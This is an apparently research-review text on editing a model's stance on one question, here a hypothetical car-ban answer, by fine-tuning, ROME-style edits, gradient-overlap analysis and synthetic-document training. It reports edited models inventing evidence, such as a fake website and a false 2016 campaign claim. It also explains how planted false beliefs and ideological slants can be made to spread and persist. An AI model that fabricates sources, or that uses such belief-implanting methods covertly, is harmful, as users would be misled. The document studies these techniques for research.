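Better training might do less harm. Yang and colleagues argue that editing studies usually set fine-tuning up badly, by training on each example until the model has fully memorised it before moving to the next. When they made repeated passes through 1,000 facts, FT-M's accuracy on paraphrases in one test rose from 67% to 92%. Updating the model on several facts at once also reduced the harm to its general abilities. The FT-M results on opinions may therefore understate what fine-tuning can do. But both improvements need many examples, so a developer who trains on a single question and answer can't use them.

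Even the improved recipe can spread an edit too widely. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) used it to teach a Llama model 3,000 facts from each of two standard collections. Locality fell to 1.9 out of 100 on one collection and to 51 on the other. The usual training loss doesn't limit changes in the probabilities of other answers, so they added terms that hold those probabilities near their original values, and they stopped raising the new answer's probability once it was high enough. Locality rose to 45 and 86. On the first collection, accuracy on paraphrases fell from 56% to 47%, though it did not fall for a second model, Qwen2.5.

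Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the usual locality measures are often too insensitive to distinguish one method from another. That would matter for a small difference, such as the one between LoRA and FT-M in the table, but it can't explain a fall from 1.7 to nearly zero.

### Adding the reasons to the trained answer

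Cao and colleagues found that an edited model could give evidence for its new stance when asked. They began each prompt with an instruction to answer the question directly and then include supporting evidence, which raised ROME's score on Llama's target questions from 0.99 to 1.91. Answering first may have helped, because the model had already stated its new stance when it started giving evidence.

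A developer can't add an instruction to every user's message, or may not want to, so Cao and colleagues built the evidence into the training:

1. Edit the model to state the new stance.
2. Ask the edited model for its answer together with supporting evidence.
3. Join the stance and that evidence into one longer answer.
4. Run the edit again with the longer answer as the target.

The table shows how this changed the results for Llama, with the plain edit before each arrow and the evidence-aligned edit after it.

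| Test | ROME | FT-M |
|---|---|---|
| Target question | 0.99 → 1.64 | 1.00 → 1.90 |
| Paraphrase | 1.04 → 1.61 | 0.97 → 1.58 |
| Question that names the old stance | 0.79 → 1.23 | 0.78 → 1.28 |
| Multiple choice | 94.5% → 81.0% | 81.7% → 85.9% |
| Multiple choice after analysing evidence | 33.0% → 73.1% | 9.1% → 70.8% |
| Challenge from the user | 0.91 → 1.21 | 0.48 → 0.67 |
| Same person, another issue | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.16 → 0.36 |
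| Another person, same issue | 0.75 → 1.46 | 0.07 → 0.27 |

Some of the gain on the target question was expected, because the scale gives its second point for evidence and the new training answers contain evidence. The multiple-choice test with analysis is better evidence of a real improvement, because the model has to discuss the evidence before choosing an answer. On that test, FT-M rose from 9% to 71%.

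The models learned to cite mostly invented evidence. One edited model supported Harris's supposed opposition to higher taxes with a website called KamalaFacts.com and a statement from a 2016 presidential campaign, although Harris didn't run for president that year. Cao and colleagues study these edits as a security threat, and convincing inventions would help an attacker, but an honest developer would have to write or check the reasons by hand.

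An edited model could also repeat its evidence as rigidly as its stance. After an FT-M edit, Mistral answered that Donald Trump supports a legal requirement to hire women and minorities. It gave the same three sources, in nearly the same words, for both the target question and a paraphrase. When a user disputed the claim, the model switched to equal pay, a different policy, and concluded that Trump supports that.

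Cao and colleagues found a larger weakness in longer arguments. In 200 examples, a simulated user asked the target question, disputed the answer, and then disputed it again in different words.

| Model and edit | First answer | After one challenge | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ROME with evidence | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama, FT-M with evidence | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, ROME with evidence | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
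| Mistral, FT-M with evidence | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

By the second challenge, Llama had abandoned the new stance every time. Cao and colleagues offer two reasons: the training consisted of single questions with no argument, and language models tend to give in to insistent users. A third may be that the user in these conversations is right, so the user's message and the model's original knowledge both support the old stance. A user who insisted that everyone favours car bans would also put pressure on the patched model, but in that case the model's new answer would not be a falsehood about a named person.

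The evidence-aligned edits barely affected general reasoning. On tests of common sense, school mathematics and fact-checking, every average stayed within 2 points of the original model's score. But the FT-M version had lost most of its accuracy about other politicians' stances. A developer who ran only these general tests would have missed this loss.

If the car-ban developer trains the model to answer "I don't take a side on this", the edit resembles the plain edits, because it states a position without giving reasons. An answer that sets out the case on air quality, disabled residents' access and shop trade, and explains why no verdict follows, is closer to the evidence-aligned edits. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the longer answer would work better, especially for users who ask the model to reason first, although they never tested an edit towards neutrality.

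### Training on answer letters

Opinion surveys provide thousands of ready-made questions that a model can answer with a letter. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on about 70% of a set of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. Jo wanted the model to choose each letter as often as the public did. For example, if 54% of people called education spending a top priority, the model should give that answer a probability of 54%.

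Training moved the model's answers to the survey questions closer to the public's. Jo measured the gap between them with the Wasserstein distance, which grows with how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to make the two match. The average gap fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the trained questions and 0.13 on held-out ones.

The trained model's free-form answers, however, were not discernibly different from the original's. Jo asked both models eight open questions, 100 times each, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo considers the lack of difference unsurprising because the training only adjusted answer letters. The comparison could have missed a modest shift in emphasis, since Jo read the answers for general trends and did not score them. Still, the result agrees with the CAA edits, which changed answer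 letters far more than written sentences.

Training changed which letters the model chose even on subjects outside the training. In a further experiment with a larger set of surveys, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. In all but one combination, its answers on the untrained topic came closer to the public's. Training on politics, for instance, brought its answers about trust in institutions closer. The model also gave fewer correct answers on almost all of the subjects Jo showed from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that also uses lettered options.

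At least part of the first of these findings may come from the model becoming less confident, rather than from related opinions moving together. The original model was too sure of its answer letters, and Jo could narrow the gap from 0.22 to 0.17 just by flattening its probabilities, without teaching it anything about what people believe. Training on any survey topic might teach the model to spread its probabilities more evenly, which would improve its match with the public on other topics and make it less certain on MMLU. Jo did find that it became less certain on MMLU. But Jo's largest gains came from topics with an obvious connection, so the content probably played some part as well.

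A model can easily pick up the form of its training answers. When Jo trained the same model on a second dataset, made of short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it cut off about one story in three before the end and consistently told jokes without their punchlines. Fine-tuning on short refusals to give a verdict could also shorten unrelated answers, so the developer should check for this as well as for changes in opinion.

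Jo trained on many questions at once, so the experiment can't show what training on one multiple-choice question would do. It is still a reason to train in the format that users will see. A developer who trained a model to answer the car-ban question with "C. No verdict" could get a perfect score on multiple-choice questions while the model still recommended bans in conversation.

### From politicians' stances to a model's own

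Cao and colleagues edited what models report about other people, which differs from a model's own answer on car bans. A report about Harris can be false, and the model's training data usually contains a good deal that contradicts the edit. An even-handed answer about car bans contradicts no fact, so it may be easier to train, but there is also no named person to tie the edit to. Most direct evidence on a model's own views comes from larger training sets. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, for example, training on liberal or conservative conversations had weaker effects on questions further in meaning from the training data, though it still influenced other tasks.

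The age and size of the models matter too. Llama 3.1 and this version of Mistral date from 2024 and are far weaker than current systems. Ye and colleagues tested a newer model of similar size, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights, on questions that required it to combine an edited fact with something else it knew. They asked the questions in an ordinary chat, and another model scored how well the answers agreed with the edited fact, from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning, the two older models averaged 18 and 17, and Qwen3.5 averaged 50. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5 averaged 66, with 57% of its answers scoring 100 and 24% scoring 0.

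Ye and colleagues credit the newer model's stronger ability to combine what it knows step by step. This suggests that the 1% result for reasoned answers may be too pessimistic for current models. But the two tests differ. Answering Ye and colleagues' questions requires the edited fact as an intermediate step, so a model that reasons well will use it. In Cao and colleagues' questions, the edited stance is the conclusion, and the model starts from evidence the edit didn't change, so better reasoning could lead it back to its old view more reliably. A question that has the model weigh the evidence on car bans before answering is of this second type.

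The newer model, Qwen3.5, was no less prone to carrying the trained answer over to other questions. After fine-tuning, it preferred the trained answer to the correct one on 92% of other questions about the same subject and on 93% of questions that asked the same thing about a different subject.

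## Why a change on one question reaches some questions and misses others

When Cao and colleagues edited a model's answer about one politician's stance, the new answer carried over to paraphrases but mostly failed to appear when the model had to analyse the evidence first. The edit also damaged answers about other politicians. We can explain much of this pattern with a short calculation of how far one training step on the target question moves the answer to a different question.

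### One training step and two questions

It helps to reduce each answer to one number. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives a balanced answer to prompt x, and let z(x) be the log-odds of that answer:

z(x) = ln [p(x) / (1 − p(x))]

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −3 to about 5% and +3 to about 95%. The value of z(x) depends on the model's weights. Its gradient, ∇z(x), lists how fast z(x) rises as each weight increases.

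Training on the target question x affects another prompt x′ in four steps:

1. The loss on the target question is −ln p(x), which falls at a rate of 1 − p(x) as z(x) rises.
2. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The move is η(1 − p(x))∇z(x), where η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer sets.
3. If the move is small, z(x′) changes by the inner product of its own gradient and the move. To get the inner product, multiply the two numbers for each weight and add up the results.
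4. Putting the move from step 2 into step 3 gives

Δz(x′) ≈ η (1 − p(x)) ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)

The inner product at the end measures how much the log-odds for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. A weight adds to it if increasing that weight moves both log-odds in the same direction, subtracts from it if they move in opposite directions, and contributes nothing if only one of them moves. The formula has no term for topic, so two questions on the same topic can have a small inner product, and two on different topics can have a large one.

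Ren (2025, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*) derives a general version for models with many possible outputs and illustrates it with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one update on an image of a 4, the network gave "4" a higher probability when shown a 9, but its output for a 0 hardly changed. People would also say that a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0. For policy questions, the model's similarities may differ from the ones people see, so the lead-pipe question could be closer to the target question in the model than the transport-plan question is.

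### A worked example

The overlap is the inner product divided by the target question's inner product with itself. A prompt with an overlap of 0.8 moves 0.8 times as far as the target question. The learning rate and the factor 1 − p(x) cancel, so the overlap holds for a whole training run as long as the gradients stay the same.

Suppose every question starts at log-odds of −3, and training lifts the target question by 6. The overlaps below are invented.

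| Question | Overlap | Change in log-odds | Log-odds after | Chance of a balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target question | 1.0 | +6.0 | +3.0 | 95% |
| Paraphrase | 0.8 | +4.8 | +1.8 | 86% |
| Reversed question | 0.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Transport plan | 0.2 | +1.2 | −1.8 | 14% |
| Lead pipes | 0.7 | +4.2 | +1.2 | 77% |

A developer who tested only the target question and the paraphrase would mistakenly conclude from the 95% and 86% results that the patch had worked. The model would still take the ban for granted in most transport plans, and it would hedge more often about lead in drinking water than on the reversed question about cars.

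Training harder on the target question doesn't fix this. To bring the transport plan to 50%, the developer would have to lift the target question by 15 instead of 6, which would push the lead-pipe question above 99.9%. An overlap can also be negative, in which case the patch makes a balanced answer less likely. At −0.2, the chance would fall from 5% to 1.5%.

The overlaps depend on which weights the developer trains, because only those weights count in the inner product. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) write the total as a sum with one term for each trained layer. Two training runs on different layers can therefore teach the model the same answer but affect its answers to other questions differently. That would explain why Yang and colleagues' results on paraphrases depended so much on which part of the network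 they trained.

### Overlaps in real models

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested whether gradients predict which related facts a model updates after an edit. For example, a model edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen should also infer that he speaks Arabic. For each pair of facts, they computed the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is the inner product rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They then edited two older models, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, and measured how well the models updated the related facts. The correlation between gradient similarity and the success of these updates reached 0.85.

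The failures also fit this account. Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answered "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar, so an edit that made "Syria" more likely in one also made it more likely in the other, where it should have become less likely. Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models also tended to answer "Syria", and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In a model that handles Chinese and English, gradient similarities between the two languages were mostly near zero, and edits in one language seldom changed answers in the other. The car-ban developer will probably have the same kind of trouble with reversed questions and translations.

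Qin and colleagues point out that the correlation they found does not establish a cause. Their editing methods also calculate a change to the weights instead of taking ordinary training steps, so the formula applies to them only loosely. More seriously for the lead-pipe question, gradient similarity predicted the wanted changes in their tests but did not correlate significantly with changes to facts that should have stayed the same.

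According to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), strong overlap between an edited fact and a neighbouring fact helps if the neighbour should change in a way that agrees with the edit. If the neighbour should stay the same or change differently, the same overlap makes the two conflict. A developer therefore can't simply aim for high or low overlap, because high overlap helps with the paraphrase but causes problems with the lead-pipe question.

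### What the linear picture leaves out

The formula is a linear approximation of how the model's outputs change with its weights. It is accurate for a tiny step, but a training run takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the resulting error by comparing a fine-tuned model with its straight-line approximation. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, and varied a penalty that holds the weights near their starting values. When the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, the gap between model and approximation doubled from 1.7 to 3.4 as the penalty weakened and the weights moved about five times as far. With no penalty, the weights moved even further but the gap fell to 2.8, so distance is only a rough guide to the error. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning did not always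 follow the straight-line approximation. The invented percentages above are best read as a ranking of the questions.

Real answers also consist of many tokens, each depending on the ones before it, whereas the worked example has one number per question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to models that refuse harmless requests. It considers only the first token, because earlier research found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. That simplification may work for an answer that opens with either "Yes" or "People disagree", but not for the transport plan, which can open with the same sentence whether or not it later closes every street to cars.

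The dependence on earlier tokens may also explain why edits failed when Cao and colleagues asked the model for an analysis before its verdict. By the time the model gives its verdict on car bans, its input contains the question and several paragraphs it has just written about exhaust fumes and shop trade, whereas the patch trained it on the question alone. The gradient after those paragraphs may have little in common with the gradient used in the patch, in which case the model keeps its old verdict.

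### Why the push fades once the answer fits

The factor 1 − p(x) in the formula is the gap between the model's current answer and the trained one. In the worked example, it falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so a step at the end of training moves the model's answers about a twentieth as far as a step at the beginning. This applies to every question, including the paraphrase and the transport plan.

This makes it impractical to reach distant questions by repeating one example. Increasing the target question's lift from 6 to 15 would take more than 6,000 times as many steps as reaching 6 did, if the learning rate and gradients stayed the same. In practice, the run ends with the transport plan near 14%. A second training question that the model still got wrong would have its own large gap, which would keep moving the weights.

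Continued training can even make other good answers less probable. Ren fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and tracked the probability of various other answers to 500 of the prompts. Rewordings of the trained answer became more probable at first and then less probable, while the probability of the trained answer kept rising. Ren's explanation is that training has two effects on a rewording. It raises the rewording's probability because the rewording resembles the trained answer, but every gain for the trained answer also takes probability from the other answers. The first effect is stronger early on, but it shrinks as the model's predictions get closer to the trained answer. A developer who trains for too long on one text about car bans may therefore get a model that recites the text and seldom expresses the same position in other words.

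Answers to other training questions, by contrast, kept becoming more probable even for prompts they didn't fit. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) suggest this may be why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. In the car-ban case, phrases about access for disabled residents might turn up in an answer about pedestrian signals, where nobody asked about cars.

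### One example fits many rules

A model that fits the training pair perfectly may not have learned the rule about car bans that the developer meant to teach. Several other rules produce the same answer to the target question and so have the same loss. These rules differ from the intended one only on questions that were not in the training data.

| Rule that fits the training pair | Paraphrase | Transport plan | Lead pipes |
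|---|---|---|---|
| Give this answer to these exact words | No change | No change | No change |
| Give no verdict when a question opens with "Should cities" | No change | No change | Changes |
| Take no side on car bans, whatever the task | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Give no verdict on any question of city policy | Changes | No change | Changes |
| Hedge about everything | Changes | Changes | Changes |

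Only the third rule does what the developer wants. Nothing in the training pair favours it over the others, so which rule the model learns must depend on what the model was like before the patch.

Which questions a patch reaches can depend on the model's earlier training. Suppose that 0.7 of the target question's inner product with itself comes from weights that handle yes-or-no questions on city policy, 0.2 from weights that handle cars in city centres, and 0.1 from weights that respond to the exact wording. The lead-pipe question shares only the first group with the target question, so its overlap is 0.7. The transport plan shares only the second, so its overlap is 0.2. If earlier training had instead left the first group with 0.2 and the second with 0.7, the same patch, trained on the same data, would bring the transport plan to 77% and the lead-pipe question to only 14%. Earlier training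 may also have tied many answers to a persona, and a patch that changed the persona would reach all of them.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, prove which weights fine-tuning reaches in very simple networks, where each input feature has its own separate weights. Many settings of the weights fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and training reaches the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for using a feature is generally smaller if the network relied on it heavily in pretraining, so fine-tuning tends to reuse what the network already has.

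The theorem has exceptions. How strongly earlier training affects which rule a network learns depends on the size of the network's initial weights and their balance between layers, and in two of the four regimes that Anguita and colleagues describe, it has no effect. They found that the same settings matter in image classifiers and in small networks that do modular arithmetic, but they did not test language models. Their work makes it plausible that a language model's earlier training determines which rule it learns, but a developer cannot use these results to predict which rule a particular model will learn.

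A rule can also rest on something the developer never noticed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines models that behave badly on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. A handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, mostly because of differences in the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, further training could again make the models worse and then better. If the car-ban answer runs to four paragraphs and the model usually replies in one, "write four paragraphs" is another rule that fits the training pair.

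### When a change elsewhere is unavoidable

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, if a certain overlap condition holds, ordinary training will not find a tiny weight change that fixes one answer and leaves everything else alone. Such a change seems possible because large models have far more weights than one example needs, so a developer might hope to avoid spill-over by changing the weights as little as possible.

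Training can move the weights only along the gradients at the training examples and combinations of those gradients. For a given set of other questions, the condition holds with overlap γ if moving the weights one unit along each of these directions produces an average squared change of at least γ² in the answers to those questions. When γ is positive, every direction available to training therefore changes at least some of those answers.

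Under this condition, the average squared change on the other questions is at least

c (γr / σ)²

where r is the size of the change that the training examples require, σ is the fastest rate at which moving the weights changes the answers to those examples, and c is a constant. With a single training example and one number per answer, the bound reduces to the terms of the worked example:

average squared change elsewhere ≥ c × (change on the target)² × (average squared overlap)

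For a set of questions that all resemble the lead-pipe one, the right-hand side is c × 6² × 0.7². In a linear model, c is 1 and the two sides are equal, which gives the change of 4.2 in the table. The theorem also covers nonlinear models, with a smaller c, if their gradients change slowly near the starting weights and the required change is small enough.

The bound still applies when weight changes are small, because the weights have to move some minimum distance for the target answer to change at all, and training moves them along the shared directions. A penalty on movement shortens the distance but leaves the direction mostly unchanged. If a penalty halved the movement in the worked example, the lead-pipe question would reach only 29%, but the target question would stop at 50%. The proof also depends on the linear approximation being accurate, and smaller movements make it more accurate.

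The bound applies to any set of questions, including those whose answers the developer wants to change. If paraphrases meet the condition, the patch is certain to change their answers too. But because the bound concerns squared changes, it doesn't show whether those answers change in the right direction.

The guarantee is also weaker for language models than it may sound. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, whereas fine-tuning uses log-probabilities. The direction with the least effect on other questions sets the overlap γ, so adding training examples can lower γ but not raise it, and Awasthi and colleagues note that the result weakens as the training set grows. The guarantee may be weak even for a patch with one question, because a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the answer, and each of these outputs adds a direction. If some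 of those directions barely affect other questions, γ will be close to zero and the theorem will guarantee almost nothing.

Awasthi and colleagues experimented on models far simpler than a chatbot: a linear model, a two-layer network, and a network with a single attention layer, the component that lets language models relate words to one another. They trained each model on two artificial populations of inputs, fine-tuned it on a few changed answers from the first population, and measured how much its answers on the second changed. They also controlled how many of six underlying directions the two populations shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on the second population rose from 0.003 when they shared no directions to 0.156 when they shared all six in the linear model, and from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention model. Penalising changes to the attention model's weights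 made those changes substantially smaller, but answers on the second population still changed a lot when the overlap was large.

They also tested whether spill-over depends on how close the inputs are. Spill-over grew as the second population spread further from the first, though it should have shrunk if closeness were the cause. Part of that growth is probably because they spread the population out by making its inputs larger, and larger inputs produce larger changes in a linear model. They say more detailed experiments are needed to confirm the explanation for real language models.

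They suggest controlling the direction of the update as well as its size. Some methods for training a model on a series of tasks already do this by removing the part of each update that would interfere with earlier tasks. The developer training on the car-ban question could likewise remove the part that changes the lead-pipe answer. If the gradients for the two questions are equally long and their overlap is 0.7, each step would keep 51% of its effect on the car-ban question, and the developer could make up the rest by training for longer. This protects only the questions on the developer's list and others with very similar gradients.

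## Widening the training data with paraphrases, conversations and documents

A model could learn many different rules from one question and answer, and a developer can eliminate some of them by adding examples. If the training data includes questions about car bans that don't open with "Should cities", a rule about those two words no longer fits all the data. A rule that covers only direct questions no longer fits if the data includes a balanced transport plan. In roughly increasing order of cost, the additions can be rewordings of the target question, conversations and tasks on the same subject, or thousands of documents written as if the new view were already established.

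### Rewording and reordering

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models on the biographies from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the rest. The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly in every case, but their ability to answer questions depended on how many versions of each biography they had seen.

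| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to read each person's details from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one version of each biography, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birthday, this university and this subject works at Meta, so a question that gave only the person's name didn't contain enough information for it to answer. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered versions, the classifier identified the employer almost every time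 from the first sentence, before any of the details had appeared.

The car-ban patch could fail in the same way. If every training prompt opens with the question and every answer opens with air quality, the model may learn to withhold a verdict only when the text follows that order. The developer can easily put the question at the end of a long message or in the middle of a complaint about parking, and vary the order in which the answers discuss air quality, disabled access and shop trade.

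When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people with the biographies from the start of training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. They also found that writing several versions of the biographies for only some of the people raised accuracy for everyone else.

These models had 124 million weights and no other training. Allen-Zhu and Li warn that adding variety only during fine-tuning is often too late, but variety does seem to help an already trained model. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model answered questions much more accurately after training on three paraphrased biographies per person than after training on one.

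Zhu and colleagues also warn that a language model can alter the facts when it paraphrases, and they suggest changing only the formatting, such as by adding quotation marks or indents. When the training data expresses an opinion, a paraphrase can similarly add a verdict that the original answer lacked. If ten of 200 generated answers end by calling a ban "worth trying", the developer is training the model towards both positions. Formatting changes avoid this problem, but they would do little to prepare the model for users who phrase the question differently.

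Even well-varied training leaves gaps in how a model can use a fact. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested models that could recall everyone's birth month. These models failed when asked whether the month was even-numbered, unless they first wrote the month down. They were barely better than chance at comparing two people's details, and they could almost never name a person from a description. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial models. A model that reasons before it answers can avoid part of the problem by writing the fact down first.

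### Adding questions that should keep their answers

Paraphrases can spread the new answer too widely, because they don't show the model which answers should stay the same. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) measured this in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* by teaching 10,000 false facts at once to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they added 15 loose paraphrases, made by putting random text in front of the original sentence. They then added 20 unrelated facts that the edit should not change.

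| Training data | Trained facts | Paraphrases | Facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| With paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| With paraphrases and unrelated facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |

The unedited model scored 83.5% in the last column, so the unrelated facts prevented most but not all of the damage. The test is lenient, since the model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. The training also made the model's free text much more repetitive. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text at the same time largely fixed this but slightly lowered the other scores.

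Gangadhar and Stratos edited one fact at a time in a smaller model, and got better results when they added facts similar to the edited one to the training data than when they added random facts. For the car-ban patch, this suggests adding questions like the one about lead pipes, with their usual answers, rather than questions about cooking.

A near miss of this kind can also help the patch reach further. In the worked example with invented overlaps, training on the car-ban question alone raised its log-odds of a balanced answer by 6, those of the lead-pipe question by 4.2 and those of the transport plan by 1.2. Suppose the developer adds the lead-pipe question with its plain yes, and this holds its log-odds exactly where they were. Let a be the total push along the car-ban gradient and b the push along the lead-pipe gradient. With an overlap of 0.7 between the two questions, and gradients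 of equal length, the pushes must satisfy

a + 0.7b = 6
0.7a + b = 0

which gives a ≈ 11.76 and b ≈ −8.24. If the transport plan shares nothing with the lead-pipe question, its log-odds rise by 0.2 × 11.76, or about 2.35, instead of 1.2. Its chance of a balanced answer, which started at 5%, then reaches 34% instead of 14%. Training can no longer rely on the weights that handle every yes-or-no question about city policy, so it makes more use of the weights that handle cars in city centres. Real gradients won't separate this neatly, but the example explains why a question with an unchanged answer can do more for a patch than another paraphrase.

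### Conversations and political tasks

Fine-tuning on conversations easily changes a model's political opinions. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), 1,000 slanted pairs of prompts and answers were enough to shift the leanings of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 across different topics. GPT-3.5, the more capable of the two, shifted more. This transfer helps a developer who wants an opinion to carry over to new questions, but it makes changing a single opinion harder.

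Questions and answers are only one of the forms that such data can take. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, trained three models towards each of five positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. Their training data combined four tasks:

- answering questions about policy, based on recorded statements by American politicians
- filling in gaps in party manifestos
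- ranking political statements by how well they fit an ideology
- identifying the policy areas and subjects of bills in Congress

Paschalides and colleagues trained each model in two stages, first towards the left or right in general and then towards one of the five positions. They tested the models by having them rank statements, take political questionnaires and cast simulated votes on bills. They report that fine-tuning brought the models significantly closer to the intended positions, and that naming the ideology in the prompt added only a little.

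A simulated vote tests an opinion better than a paraphrase does, because the model has to act on the view, as it does when it drafts a transport plan. But the models had trained on statement rankings and bills, so familiarity with the tasks may explain part of the result. The training also aimed to teach a whole ideology, so consistency across topics counts as a success there, whereas it would count as spill-over in the car-ban patch.

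The developer can still use the same mixture of tasks. Besides direct questions, the training data could include a transport plan that presents options with and without private cars, a neutral summary of a council's proposal, and a conversation where the user demands a verdict twice. It should also include a speech in favour of a ban, written as persuasively as before.

### Documents that take a claim for granted

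Synthetic document fine-tuning goes further and trains a model on thousands of machine-written texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. It imitates the way a model acquires most of its knowledge, from many texts that mention the same thing for different purposes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
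2. Have a language model list types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each type.
3. Generate the documents, about 500 tokens each on average, and have a model criticise and revise them.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and leave the tag out of the loss.
5. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model to predict the text, using LoRA.

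Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with another. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, training a separate copy for each claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then used three groups of tests to measure what they call belief depth.

| What the test measures | Examples for the cake claim |
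|---|---|
| Generality: does the model use the claim where nobody mentions it? | Writing code for a smart oven, giving safety advice for a bakery, estimating a bakery's maintenance budget |
| Robustness: does the claim survive scrutiny? | A warning that the model's training was false, a request to find errors in a text, a debate with another model |
| Internal representation: does the claim look like ordinary knowledge inside the model? | Classifiers that separate true from false statements using the model's internal activity |

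The models mostly passed the first two groups of tests, except on the most implausible claims. They used the claims in code and in estimates several steps removed from the documents. In four-turn debates, they often argued back, citing details from the world the documents described. With a persuasive system prompt, the unmodified model also used a claim in its work, but it often gave the claim up when challenged. AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method, did poorly throughout.

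The models that Cao and colleagues edited abandoned their new positions much more readily, and their Llama model had done so by the second challenge. The challenger was right in both experiments, so that alone can't explain why the edited models changed their answers. The document-trained model was almost nine times as large, and it had learned a network of supporting details instead of one answer.

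Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, and asked it to think critically for up to 30 steps before answering. More thinking did not consistently weaken its belief in the claims. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs while reasoning. This is encouraging for a patch that has to hold when the model is asked to work through the evidence first, a test that most of Cao and colleagues' edits failed.

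Evidence from inside the model is more mixed. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements usually labelled the implanted claims true and the facts they had replaced false. A stricter classifier, trained partly on implanted claims, still identified most of them as false, missing only the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues point out that the stricter classifier may be detecting traces of the artificial documents, so its success doesn't prove that the model represents the claims as false.

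### Why variety matters more than repetition

Documents differ from paraphrases in variety as well as number. To isolate the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the training set at 40,000 texts and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the description written in step 1.

The paraphrases did about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but much worse on its implications and on tasks that depended on it. A developer who tested the car-ban patch only with direct questions would therefore see little benefit from the extra variety and might stop at paraphrases. The model could then keep drafting transport plans that closed every street to private cars.

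The results improved a good deal when the documents stated the claim clearly and were consistent with the described world. Making the documents realistic had little effect. It made no difference whether they attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to none.

The number of documents mattered up to a point. Models typically began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible claims required more. For plausible claims, the developer can generate fewer documents and train on them repeatedly. But for one implausible claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones reduced belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

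Slocum and colleagues also replaced the documents with invented conversations in which the assistant took the claim for granted. These worked as well as documents if the loss included the user's messages. With the usual loss, which counts only the assistant's words, the claims took hold less firmly. Using conversations also let them train GPT-4.1 through a commercial service that didn't accept plain documents, and the claims took hold especially well in that model. Developers can therefore write the data as conversations, as long as the conversations are as varied as the documents would have been.

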